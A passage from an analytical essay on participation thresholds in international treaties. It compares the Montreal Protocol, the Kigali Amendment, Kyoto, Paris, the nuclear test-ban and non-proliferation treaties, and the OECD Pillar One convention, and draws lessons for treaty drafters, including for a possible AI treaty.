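According to Bellelli and colleagues, Wagner found that ratifications encouraged one another, which shortened the average time to ratify by 12 per cent, or 208 days. These figures imply that countries would otherwise have taken about four years and nine months on average. Wagner considers economic dependence, concern for reputation and a sense of fairness as explanations. Economic dependence seems to have had the strongest effect, with trade relationships accounting for an 11 per cent reduction in the time to ratify. Bellelli and colleagues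 think the effect is probably larger for this treaty than for others because of its trade ban.

The direction of this result supports Barrett, since free riding would produce the opposite. But seven months out of nearly five years is a modest effect for a treaty that is supposed to have tipped. It is also an average, which could combine a large effect on countries such as India with almost none on those that had already decided to join. And because membership becomes steadily more attractive in Wagner's model, the estimate is about how quickly states joined and cannot easily show whether some would have stayed out permanently without the ban.

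In earlier work, Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) also rejected free riding as an explanation of how states behaved towards the Protocol, but they found little sign that states influenced one another. The findings may differ because Wagner's method uses the date of each ratification. If a state would have joined anyway but did so seven months sooner because its trading partners had, a comparison of members with non-members might miss that influence.

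Werth, Russo and Sanches (2024), in *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements*, extend this approach to global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020. In their model, countries can differ, leave a treaty as well as join it, and be unsure how much they will gain when others ratify. They use ratification dates to estimate whether each new member makes joining more or less attractive to the rest. They then simulate how measures that make joining more attractive could bring all countries into a treaty sooner. Such simulations are useful to treaty drafters, but they depend on the model's account of why states join, and a model fitted to many treaties does not isolate the effect of Montreal's trade ban.

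### Would states have joined anyway?

A rival account holds that the treaty succeeded because protecting the ozone layer was worth much more than it cost. Barrett accepts much of this. Ozone depletion harms every country, mainly by causing more deaths from skin cancer, and replacing CFCs cost relatively little. The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make the substitutes. Barrett calls these starting conditions "unusually favourable". In terms of the five-state example, the benefit a state gained from its own contribution may have been close to or even above the cost, in which case it would have needed little persuading to contribute.

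Murdoch and Sandler (1997) took this argument furthest in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*. They found that countries' cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s, before the Protocol's limits applied, were consistent with a model in which each country decides for itself how much to contribute. On this view, the treaty mostly formalized what governments were already willing to do.

However, governments and companies knew from September 1987 what limits were coming, so some of the early cuts may have been preparations for the treaty. Willingness to cut in the 1980s also can't explain why more states joined in the 1990s. India's plans to expand production suggest that, for India at least, the benefits alone were not enough.

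The cost of substitutes was not fixed either. DuPont, the leading American producer, had reasons to welcome a phase-out, because its CFCs had come off patent and no longer earned large profits, and it had already researched alternatives. But Stephen Andersen, who worked on the issue at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Inside Climate News that industry opposed the treaty until it was signed. He had organised an event on alternatives in Montreal at which companies disclosed so little that it was "almost a joke". Once governments had signed, the companies looked again and found they could do much more than they had expected.

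Dugoua (2021) tested this more systematically, in what she describes as the first quantitative study of whether the Protocol led to more research on CFC substitutes. A later version, *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, concludes that the Protocol increased both science and innovation. Within a decade, production and consumption of CFCs had fallen by more than 80 per cent. Cheap substitutes were therefore partly a result of the treaty and can't fully explain its success.

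This evidence does not show that the trade ban was necessary. Limits on consumption in the rich countries might have created a market for substitutes even without restrictions on trade with outsiders. Most plausibly, different states joined for different reasons. Many rich countries had enough to gain that they would probably have acted without a penalty, and the threshold assured them that other large consumers would act too. The ban and the Fund probably mattered most for countries with growing industries and other priorities. Montreal is therefore good evidence that a trade measure can bring in reluctant states once the main economies have joined, but weaker evidence that it can bring in the main economies themselves.

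### The Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016, at a meeting in Kigali, the parties agreed to reduce HFCs as well. *The Kigali Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, 2016) adds limits on HFCs to the Protocol as a new Article 2J. As an amendment, it binds only the parties that ratify it.

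The Kigali Amendment has two participation thresholds. Most of its duties needed 20 ratifications and took effect on 1 January 2019. Its rules on trade with non-parties need 70 ratifications and cannot take effect before 1 January 2033. The original Protocol also required ratifying states to account for a minimum share of consumption, but the amendment does not.

This arrangement let willing countries start early without requiring a small group to cut off trade with everyone else. It also gave reluctant countries many years to join before they faced a penalty. But a government with no interest in the amendment could delay ratifying until shortly before 2033 without losing any trade. In the original Protocol, the import ban was due only a year after the treaty took effect.

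Many states have joined all the same. For each of several treaties, *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* compares members' emissions with those of a weighted average of non-members, chosen to resemble the members. It finds that the Kigali Amendment sharply reduced its members' HFC emissions, while the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement had no detectable effect on emissions. It attributes the difference to Montreal's design, which lets members deny benefits to a particular state that refuses to cooperate.

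The ban on HFC trade with non-parties does not begin until 2033, which complicates that explanation. Companies may already be planning for it, but other features that Kigali inherited from Montreal could also account for the result. Members already had the Fund, a working system for reporting data and an industry used to replacing one refrigerant with another. American chemical companies and some Republican senators pressed the first Trump administration to join, according to Inside Climate News. The White House delayed, and the United States ratified in 2022.

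More than 150 parties have ratified, over twice the number that the trade rules require, so the date is the only condition left before those rules take effect. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* records nine ratifications between August and December 2025, including those of Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Malta (on 19 December).

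## The Kyoto Protocol, a threshold without a trade measure

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol to the UN's framework convention on climate change on 11 December 1997, ten years after Montreal. The treaty had a similar participation threshold, but it addressed a much harder problem and had no trade ban to back it. It limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012 to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels.

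Europe came to Kyoto offering to cut its emissions by 15 per cent if the other OECD countries did the same. They refused, and Europe settled for 8 per cent. The United States agreed to cut by 7 per cent, and Japan and Canada by 6 per cent. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and Australia could emit 8 per cent more. Developing countries had no limits, and the treaty did not restrict trade with countries that stayed out.

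### Fifty-five states and 55 per cent

Under Article 25, the Protocol would enter into force ninety days after at least 55 members of the framework convention had ratified it. These had to include industrialised states that together produced at least 55 per cent of all industrialised states' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

Every ratification counted towards the first number, so China counted as much as Fiji. Only the 34 industrialised countries that had officially reported their emissions by the day of adoption counted towards the second. Ukraine, a large emitter, had not reported by then, so its ratification in 2004 added nothing to the share.

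Japan and Canada at first wanted a threshold of 75 per cent. Raúl Estrada, who chaired the talks, insisted on a footnote warning ministers that this would give one country a veto. The United States had 36.1 per cent of the emissions counted toward the threshold, so the other countries could not have reached 75 per cent on their own. Estrada proposed 60 per cent and then 55. In the final session Canada asked for 65 per cent and Japan for 60, but Estrada ruled that there was no consensus for a change.

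Canada's figure would have killed the treaty. Without the United States, the other countries had 63.9 per cent between them.

The lower threshold also had a drawback. Because Kyoto could take effect without the United States, the Americans could refuse to join and still hope to benefit from other countries' cuts. But a veto would probably not have changed their minds, because a state that expects to lose from a treaty has no reason to save it. Böhringer and Vogt (2004), in *The Dismantling of a Breakthrough*, argue that complying would have cost the United States more than Americans were willing to pay to limit global warming.

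### How Russia and Japan became pivotal

The United States signed the Protocol in November 1998 but never ratified it, and George W. Bush's new administration rejected it in March 2001.

| Countries that stay out | Share of 1990 emissions among the rest |
|---|---|
| United States (36.1%) | 63.9% |
| United States and Russia (17.4%) | 46.5% |
| United States and Japan (8.5%) | 55.4% |
| United States and Australia (2.1%) | 61.8% |
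| United States, Japan and Australia | 53.3% |

After the American refusal, the treaty could lose only another 8.9 per cent and still enter into force. Russia's share was almost twice that, so the treaty could not enter into force without it. Russia could have blocked the treaty even with a threshold of 50 per cent, the highest that developing countries had wanted.

The treaty could take effect without Japan, but only if nearly everyone else joined. According to India Environment Portal's *PACT POLITICS* at the time, the European Union needed Russia, the other former communist countries, and either Japan or both Canada and Australia. If Australia also stayed out, the treaty could not take effect without Japan, and Australia stayed out until December 2007.

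### What the pivotal states gained

Kyoto's terms were still unsettled when states were deciding whether to join, whereas most of the models described earlier assume that a treaty's terms are fixed by then. The 1997 text did not settle how much credit countries would get for carbon absorbed by their forests, or how freely they could trade emission rights. Governments settled these questions in Bonn in July 2001 and in Marrakesh that November, when the treaty's supporters most needed Russia and Japan.

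*RESCUED or DOOMED*, from India's Centre for Science and Environment, calls the Bonn meeting "an exercise in maintaining quorum". Böhringer's *Climate Politics From Kyoto to Bonn* (2001) likewise concludes that the Protocol survived only because the European Union agreed to effectively relax the limits for Japan, Canada, Australia and Russia. By contrast, *Beyond Bonn*, from the American think tank C2ES, welcomes Europe's retreat because it let countries meet their targets more cheaply.

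The UNFCCC decision *Land use, land-use change and forestry* (2001) capped the credits each country could claim for managing its existing forests. The caps are in tonnes of carbon, each tonne equivalent to 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

| Country | Yearly cap (million tonnes of carbon) | Cap as a share of 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | Kyoto target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 13 | 4.1% | 6% cut |
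| Canada | 12 | 9.6% | 6% cut |
| Russia | 33 | 5.1% | No increase |

Japan could therefore meet up to about two thirds of its promised cut with forest credits, though this estimate is rough because the targets also covered five other gases. Germany emitted more than twice as much as Canada in 1990, but its cap on forest credits was only 1.24 million tonnes. Governments considered both each country's forest data and the effort it would need to meet its target when they set the caps. They first gave Russia a cap of 17.63 million tonnes, then raised it to 33 million after Russia made its own submission.

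Russia could comply without forest credits. Its economy had shrunk after the Soviet Union ended, and by 2005 its emissions were 28.7 per cent below its limit. Extra credits gave it more emission rights to sell. Critics called such surpluses "hot air", because a country that bought them could meet its target without anyone cutting emissions.

The surplus was large compared with what other countries needed. Barrett gives each country's distance from its target in 2005 as a percentage of its base-year emissions. If these percentages are applied to 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, Russia could have sold rights to about 690 million tonnes a year, while the European Community, Japan and Canada together exceeded their limits by only about 510 million. Had the United States taken part, it would have exceeded its limit by a further 1,150 million tonnes, and Russia's surplus would have fallen far short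 of the total.

This helps to explain a result in the journal version of *Climate Politics from Kyoto to Bonn* (Böhringer, 2002). In simulations of the world economy, the American withdrawal and the Bonn concessions together eliminated Kyoto's effect on global emissions. If the United States had complied under the same generous rules, they would still have fallen substantially.

### From 55 states to entry into force

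The dates of ratification, from the United Nations treaty record, show how little the number of states told anyone about the treaty's prospects.

| Date | Ratification | Total share of 1990 emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2002 | Iceland, the 55th state | 2% |
| 31 May 2002 | European Community and its 15 members | 27% |
| 4 June 2002 | Japan | 36% |
| 17 December 2002 | Canada | 44% |
| 18 November 2004 | Russia | 62% |

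After Canada ratified, Kyoto's supporters waited almost two years for Russia to do the same. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said that Russia would speed up its ratification of Kyoto. Russia knew its position was strong, and its statement on ratifying, reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, noted that the Protocol could not enter into force without Russia. Kyoto took effect on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

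### Barrett's three conditions

Barrett argues that an effective climate treaty must simultaneously attract broad participation, make its members comply, and require them to cut their emissions deeply. A treaty that does only one or two of these is easy to design. Countries will readily join a treaty and comply with it if it requires them to change very little, as Barrett (2009) points out in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*.

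Kyoto failed all three tests. It now has 192 parties, but most never had to limit their emissions. Barrett thinks that China, India and other developing countries joined only because they had no limits, and that Russia and its neighbours joined because they had surplus emission allowances. The United States stayed out partly because it feared leakage. Even if every country had joined and complied, global emissions would have kept rising.

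Fixing one of these problems tends to make another worse. The forest credits persuaded Japan and Canada to join, but reduced how much they had to cut their emissions. Tougher limits would have led more countries to stay out or break the rules.

Deep cuts were even harder to make because Kyoto's limits lasted only five years, whereas Montreal's cuts were permanent. A coal-fired power station runs for forty or fifty years, and a company planning one in 2005 could not know what limits would apply after 2012.

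### A penalty that countries impose on themselves

In 2001 governments agreed on a penalty for countries that exceeded their limits. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much between 2008 and 2012 would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period.

The penalty was weak because no country could be given a new limit without its consent. Suppose a country would have accepted a limit of 1,000 tonnes for the second period. If it faces a penalty of 130 tonnes, it can insist on a limit of 1,130 and still emit 1,000 after the deduction. It can also exceed the new limit and have the penalty carried forward again, or refuse to take part in the second period.

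The penalty was not legally binding either. Article 18 required an amendment to the Protocol for any binding consequences. Three quarters of the parties would have had to accept the amendment, and it would have bound only those that did. The parties had not adopted one by 2008.

The only punishment other countries could impose was to suspend an offender from trading emission rights. This would have hurt some of the countries that had kept their promises, because excluding a large seller raises the price buyers pay, and excluding a large buyer lowers the price sellers receive. Barrett therefore doubts that members would have agreed to use this punishment in important cases.

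Canada's case shows how little the penalty mattered. Its emissions in 2005 were about 30 per cent above its target, and its government had given up on meeting the target. Canada withdrew from the Protocol in December 2012, just before the first period ended.

### Why no tipping followed

Kyoto had no measure like Montreal's trade ban to reduce an outsider's payoff. As in the original five-state prisoners' dilemma, an outsider gained from every other country's cuts, and leakage could also bring it some of their industry. Meeting the threshold therefore gave the United States no new reason to join.

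After 2005, only a few more countries with targets ratified, and Australia was the only large one. By the time it ratified, Australia was already within its limit when changes in its forests and land use were included, so joining required little of it.

Participation also fell when the first limits expired. In Doha in 2012, governments agreed a second period from 2013 to 2020, with an average cut of 18 per cent from 1990 levels. Japan, Russia and Canada refused to take part, according to Climate Foresight's *Kyoto Protocol*. The Doha Amendment had its own participation threshold of three quarters of the parties. Although most parties had no limits to accept, it did not enter into force until December 2020, the month the second period ended.

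It is hard to infer from Kyoto what a trade measure would have added, because fossil fuels matter far more to the world economy than CFCs did, and their substitutes were more expensive. A trade measure strong enough to change American policy might have started a trade war instead. But Kyoto does show that meeting a participation threshold, even one based on shares of emissions, does not create a tipping point if countries still have an incentive to free ride.

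### The Paris Agreement took effect in eleven months

The Paris Agreement has a similar double threshold. It needed ratification by at least 55 parties producing at least 55 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions. Because the threshold counted emissions from all countries, China's and India's counted in full, and no single state was large enough to block the agreement. Governments adopted it on 12 December 2015, and it entered into force on 4 November 2016.

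The Paris Agreement took effect quickly because it required little of the countries that joined. Each country must set its own target and adopt policies to pursue it, but does not have to meet it. A target can also allow emissions to grow. China, for example, promised to reduce its carbon dioxide emissions relative to the size of its economy, rather than in total.

Shortly before the Paris conference, India announced that it would double its coal production. The rest of the world "just pretty much shrugged its shoulders", Barrett told Inside Climate News. He thinks other countries should have offered to pay the extra cost of cleaner energy, with a penalty if India refused, much as they did under the Montreal Protocol.

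Barrett and Dannenberg tested the Paris Agreement's approach in an experiment before the agreement was signed. Players chose a common goal, promised contributions towards avoiding a catastrophe, and then decided what to give, knowing only roughly how much was needed. Players who reviewed one another's promises, as governments do under the agreement, set higher goals and promised more than players who did not, but they gave barely more.

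Across the four agreements discussed so far that limit emissions, speed of entry into force is a poor guide to effect.

| Agreement | Time from adoption to entry into force | Emissions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | 11 months | No detectable effect |
| Montreal Protocol | 15 months | CFC production and consumption down by more than 80% within a decade |
| Kigali Amendment | 26 months | Members' HFC emissions sharply lower |
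| Kyoto Protocol | 86 months | No detectable effect |

A treaty can take effect quickly because states have strong reasons to join, as with the Montreal Protocol, or because joining requires little of them, as with the Paris Agreement. A treaty can also take years to enter into force, as the Kyoto Protocol did, and still change little, because the states that delay it may use the time to weaken its terms.

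### Were they useful first steps?

Supporters of Kyoto never expected its first limits to solve the problem. When the European Union decided to continue without the United States, the Swedish prime minister, Göran Persson, defended the treaty "because it is the first step". *Bonn Voyage*, a law journal article, likewise describes the targets for 2008 to 2012 as a beginning. The plan was to tighten the limits in later agreements and eventually extend them to developing countries. Even Böhringer, who thought the weakened treaty would achieve nothing directly, accepted that it might make later commitments easier.

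The second period was disappointing, since three of the most important countries refused to accept limits for it. The 37 countries that accepted them had cut their emissions by 25.3 per cent by 2018, more than they had promised. But some of that fall happened before Kyoto's limits applied. By 2005, for example, emissions in Romania and Latvia were already about half their base-year level or lower, following the collapse of their old industries.

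A fairer test compares members' emissions with what they would have emitted without the treaty. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* makes that comparison for 2005 to 2012 and finds that Kyoto had no detectable effect. Most members met their targets, but the 2008 financial crisis reduced emissions both inside and outside the treaty. Earlier studies, using different methods, reached mixed results, so a modest effect remains possible.

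The evidence on the Paris Agreement is weaker because almost every country has a target, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. The study instead compares countries that set strict targets with countries that set loose ones, from 2016 to 2022, and again finds no clear difference. If the agreement had led both groups to cut their emissions equally, this method would not detect the effect. The comparison also leaves out China and India, because they received much of the money that richer countries spent on emission cuts abroad under Kyoto.

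The Paris Agreement may also need more time. Nathaniel Keohane, president of the think tank C2ES, told Inside Climate News in 2021 that the agreement was starting to work as intended, by making countries set targets and report openly on their progress. The promised cuts are also larger. Among countries with strict targets, they average 27.5 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent under Kyoto. Barrett wants to keep the Paris Agreement and supplement it with industry agreements like the one proposed for aluminium.

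## Which states are counted, and how one state can block a treaty

The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement had the same two figures in their participation thresholds but counted different countries' emissions. As a result, Russia could block Kyoto, while no single state could block Paris. Drafters therefore have to decide which states a threshold counts, and how, as well as how high to set it.

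### Heads, shares and names

| Way of counting | Example | What it guards against | States with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | High Seas Treaty: 60 states | Too few members | None, unless nearly every state must join |
| Share of an activity | General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT, 1947): 85% of the negotiating countries' trade | Large states staying out | Any state with more than the remaining share, here 15% |
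| Named states | Test-ban treaty: 44 states | A particular rival staying out | Every state on the list |
| Mixture | Non-Proliferation Treaty: 3 named states and 40 others | Both particular absences and weak general support | The three named states |

A rule that only counts states is the easiest to meet, but it can bring a treaty into force without the states that matter most. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed 50 ratifications and took effect in January 2021, although no country with nuclear weapons had joined.

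A clause can deal with that problem by requiring the ratifying states to account for a minimum share of an activity. Beard and Mallawaarachchi argue in *Threshold effects and international environmental agreements* that the number of countries in a climate treaty matters less than how much they emit or cut. But if the ratifying states must account for 60 per cent of an activity, any state or group of states with more than 40 per cent can block the treaty. A higher threshold lets more states do this. At 85 per cent, a little over 15 per cent of the activity is enough.

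Naming the required states makes sense when a treaty would be useless or dangerous without them. However, each named state gets a veto, and the list stays fixed as circumstances change. A fixed list is a serious drawback for AI, where the leading states may change within a few years.

### The test ban's 44 vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions. Under Article XIV, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), it cannot enter into force until 180 days after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it. These states took part in the 1996 negotiations and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's lists of countries with nuclear power or research reactors.

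This criterion covered the five recognised nuclear powers, as well as India, Israel and Pakistan, without classifying the last three as nuclear powers. It also covered Bangladesh, Peru and Vietnam, giving each the same veto as the United States. The United Arab Emirates now runs four power reactors but is not on the list, because it had none in 1996.

Negotiators chose such a demanding rule because no nuclear power wanted to give up testing while a rival continued. Britain, China and Russia in particular wanted India, Israel and Pakistan bound from the start. India objected to a clause that made the treaty depend on India's ratification, and in August 1996 it blocked the negotiating conference from adopting the text. The treaty's supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which could adopt it by a majority vote. They knew that India, one of the 44 states, had already refused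 to sign.

By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing for its entry into force. But nine of the 44 states that must ratify are not among the 179: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Tonga's ratification completed ratification in the Pacific region (The Brussels Times, *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*, 2026), but Tonga is not one of the 44.

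Russia ratified the treaty in 2000, but its parliament voted in October 2023 to withdraw the ratification. The chairman of the lower house complained that the United States had failed to ratify for 23 years. A conditional promise protects states that ratify early, but they may withdraw it if others take too long to ratify.

Even if the clause had named only the five recognised nuclear powers, the treaty would still need ratification by China, Russia and the United States. A threshold of 60 states would have brought it into force many years ago, but it would not bind those three.

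Even so, nuclear tests have almost stopped. The CTBTO counts ten occasions on which countries have tested since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades, and only North Korea has tested this century. The treaty probably helped by making testing less acceptable, though several nuclear powers had already stopped before it opened for signature. But countries can abandon this restraint more easily than a treaty in force. President Trump has threatened to resume American tests "on an equal basis" with other countries.

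### Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty could start without France and China

In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and nuclear powers promise to negotiate on disarmament and not to pass their weapons on. Article IX required the treaty's three depositaries (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain) and 40 other signatories to ratify it before it could take effect.

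The three named states had led the negotiations and wanted the treaty, so they were unlikely to use their vetoes. France and China, the other two nuclear powers, had stayed out of the talks, and the clause did not require them to ratify. The treaty took effect on 5 March 1970, twenty months after it opened for signature. West Germany joined in 1975, Japan in 1976, and France and China in 1992.

About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never have, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. If the treaty had required ratification by every state on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's list, it would still not be in force, because that list includes the three states that never joined.

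The test-ban negotiators could not simply have copied this clause, because the two treaties place different demands on nuclear powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restricts states without nuclear weapons, so it could work while France was outside it, especially since France said it would behave as if it were a member. A test ban requires the nuclear powers themselves to stop testing, and each of them cares whether the others stop too.

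### 486 points out of 1,000

In October 2023 the OECD published a tax convention known as Pillar One. According to the OECD's *Inclusive Framework releases new multilateral convention to address tax challenges* (2023), the convention would give countries more rights to tax multinational companies that have markets there. It would also remove digital services taxes, which some countries levy on the local revenue of large technology companies.

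An OECD summary gives the threshold as 30 states that are home to at least 60 per cent of the parent companies the new rules would initially cover. Once this threshold is met, the states that have ratified must still decide when the convention takes effect.

The convention gives each country points based on its share of these companies. OECD Pillars' *OECD releases Pillar One Amount A Multilateral Convention* reports that the total is 1,000, that entry into force requires 600, and that the United States has 486. The other countries have 514 between them, 86 too few, so the convention cannot enter into force without the United States. If the United States ratified, the others would need only 114 points, but at least 29 of them would still have to join.

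A threshold of 500 points would have removed the American veto. But the veto also protected the other countries, which would otherwise have had to give up their digital taxes in return for a new system that the United States, home to almost half the companies, had not accepted.

The convention is not in force. Governments missed their target of signing it by mid-2024, and the OECD's *Pillar One Update from the Co-Chairs of the Inclusive Framework on BEPS* later described the final package as still in development. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the OECD's tax deal had no force in the United States. A state with a veto can thus stop a treaty without voting on it, because other governments have little reason to finish a text they expect that state to reject.

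### The states that bring the others along

In the earlier examples all states were identical, so the tipping point was a number of states. When states differ, it matters which ones join. *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2011) defines a tipping set as the smallest group of states that, by joining, can lead all the others to join.

One example has ten states, numbered 1 to 10. A state that joins gets 1 point for each other member. A state that stays out gets 0.91 points multiplied by its number, so state 1 gets 0.91 and state 10 gets 9.1. If nobody has joined, a state gets nothing by joining alone, so nobody does. Suppose state 10 joins anyway. State 1 now gets 1 point by joining, which is more than the 0.91 it gets by staying out. State 2 can then get 2 points by joining instead of 1.82, and so on up to state 9.

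| State | Payoff from staying out | Payoff from joining when its turn comes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 5 | 4.55 | 5 |
| 9 | 8.19 | 9 |
| 10, after all the others | 9.10 | 9 |

No other state can do this alone. If state 1 joins first, no other state follows. If state 9 joins first, states 1 to 8 follow, but state 10 stays out.

Full membership is not quite stable in this example, although Heal and Kunreuther treat it as stable. In the last row of the table, State 10 gets 9 points as a member and 9.1 outside, so it would leave unless something kept it in. State 9 would then have only eight fellow members and would leave too, and the agreement would collapse. The state that can bring in all the others may therefore be the one that least wants to join.

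According to Heal and Kunreuther, a real treaty can have a tipping set only if two conditions hold. The cost of joining must fall as more states join, and the cost of staying out must not fall as membership grows and must eventually exceed the cost of joining. They show that the tipping set consists of the states whose membership does most to make joining attractive to others. These need not be the states that pollute most.

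The switch to unleaded petrol is one example. The United States moved first, so it bore the cost of finding a substitute for lead and working out how to modify engines. Japanese and European carmakers then had to build suitable engines anyway to keep selling cars in the United States. Italian petrol stations began to stock unleaded fuel for German tourists several years before Italy formally adopted it. By then, other countries had to pay for little more than changes to their refineries.

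Heal and Kunreuther infer that the European Union alone was not a tipping set, since it had adopted strong climate policies and the rest of the world had not followed. They suggest that the Union and China together might be one. Both had made solar power cheaper, and Chinese participation would ease other countries' fear of losing industry to China. This is an informed guess, since they do not estimate any country's payoffs. Their method of ranking states also assumes that a state's membership influences every other state equally, though it probably influences close trading partners most.

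The idea still helps drafters decide which states to name. The clause does not need to name a state that would follow the others into the treaty, and naming one that would not follow gives it a veto but no new reason to join. The strongest reason to name a reluctant state is that the treaty would do more harm than good if that state stayed out, as several nuclear powers believed about the test ban.

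### What a pivotal state can charge

A state can ask for something in return for ratifying if the treaty cannot take effect without it. In the original five-state example with a threshold of five, each state gets 10 points if all ratify and 5 otherwise. Suppose four have ratified. The fifth would gain 5 points by joining them, so it should be willing to ratify without getting anything extra. But its ratification would also gain the other four 5 points each, or 20 in total. If they believe that it will otherwise refuse, they are better off giving it any amount below 20 points than letting the treaty fail.

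The problem is worse if two states hold out. The three that have ratified can gain only 15 points between them. If each hold-out demands 8, the demands total 16, which is more than the three can give, and the treaty fails even though all five states would have been better off with it.

In return for joining, a state that can block the treaty can obtain money, weaker duties or a concession on another subject, such as the trade terms Russia obtained while the Kyoto Protocol depended on its ratification. Weaker duties can reduce the treaty's gains for every state, while money only moves gains from one state to another.

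A hold-out can demand less if the other states can go ahead without it. In Heal and Kunreuther's example, state 10 needs only a little more than 0.1 points to make joining worthwhile. But if its refusal would block the treaty, the other nine would lose about 40 points in total, so it can demand far more. If the nine can go ahead without it, state 9 would want about 0.2 points to stay, and the nine would get 72 points between them, compared with 81 if state 10 joined. They would therefore give state 10 no more than 9 points to join.

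A state can also use its bargaining power earlier, while negotiators are choosing the threshold. Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2014), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, model this choice among unequal countries. In their model, requiring every country to join would be efficient, but a country with enough bargaining power can obtain a lower threshold that lets it free ride.

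In the five-state example, a state could do this by convincing the others that it will never accept a threshold of five, so that they settle for four.

Small countries can rarely do this, so they have more reason to want every country bound. That fits the findings of *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016), a survey of climate negotiators in which delegates from small countries with little bargaining power tended to prefer high membership requirements.

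### When governments agree and parliaments do not

Even a government that wants a treaty may be unable to ratify it. President Clinton signed the test ban on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators voting to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 senators can always block one. In October 1999 the Senate rejected the test ban by 51 votes to 48. Pillar One would need the same two-thirds majority.

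This risk grows quickly with the number of states that must ratify. Suppose that 44 governments all support a treaty and that each has an independent 95 per cent chance of getting it ratified at home. All 44 would succeed only about 10 per cent of the time. If the treaty can take effect with any 40 of the 44, the chance rises to about 93 per cent. Drafters who think they need every state on a list should therefore ask whether the treaty would still work if any four of them stayed out.

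The chances are not really independent, since one country's refusal can change the debate in another, as the Russian vote shows. Delay adds to the risk, because a new government may oppose a treaty that the previous one signed.

A difficult parliament can also strengthen a government's bargaining position. Political scientists describe treaty negotiations as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with other governments and their own legislatures at once. When an American negotiator says that the Senate will not accept a clause, other governments can't easily check whether this is true. They may weaken the treaty to satisfy the Senate, which may then reject it anyway.

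### Applying a treaty before it is in force

If a treaty seems unlikely to meet its participation threshold, one option is for governments to apply all or part of it provisionally. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way.

GATT never formally entered into force, because its members never met the threshold of 85 per cent of trade. Eight countries, including the United States and Britain, agreed to apply it provisionally from 1 January 1948. Others did the same, and GATT governed much of world trade until the World Trade Organization took over in 1995. Provisional application also let the American administration take part without asking Congress to approve the agreement.

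The commitment was weaker, however, because GATT members had to follow many of the rules only as far as their existing laws allowed, and they could leave with 60 days' notice. GATT lasted because its members wanted to keep the low tariffs they gave one another. Such an easy exit would be more dangerous where states are tempted to free ride.

### Letting ratifiers waive the condition

A treaty can also let each state decide whether it needs the protection of a threshold, because Article 24 of the Vienna Convention allows a treaty to set its own rules for entering into force.

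The Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967), which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, was to enter into force only once every state in the region had ratified it and all the nuclear powers had accepted a protocol. But any state could waive these conditions for itself when it ratified. Mexico and El Salvador did so, and the treaty was in force between them from April 1968. By 1969 eleven states had waived the conditions, enough to set up the treaty's agency. Argentina, Brazil and Chile were not bound until 1994, and Cuba, the last state in the region, ratified in 2002.

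This arrangement kept reluctant states from holding up the willing ones, and no state had to give up its weapons option before it was ready. The test ban has no such provision. States that have ratified it can hold conferences on how to "accelerate the ratification process", but they can't change the list of 44, and the treaty can be amended only after it enters into force.

A waiver would also achieve less for the test ban. Among the recognised nuclear powers, only Britain and France have ratified it, so a waiver would mostly bind countries that have no plans to test.

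### Starting the institutions early

On 19 November 1996, the test ban's signatories passed a resolution that set up a Preparatory Commission, which could make progress without the treaty being in force. The Vienna Convention supports such preparations by providing that a treaty's provisions on matters that must be settled before entry into force apply as soon as negotiators adopt the text.

The Commission has built most of a worldwide network of 337 facilities that monitor for explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and test the air for radioactive particles and gases. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. The Commission's budgets from 1997 to 2025 totaled about $3.1 billion, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

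But the Commission can't send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. This became important in February 2026, when the United States accused China of secretly carrying out a small nuclear test in June 2020. The network can reliably detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) describes the network's data on this event as inconclusive, and recommends that nuclear powers agree on voluntary measures at their former test sites until the treaty takes effect.

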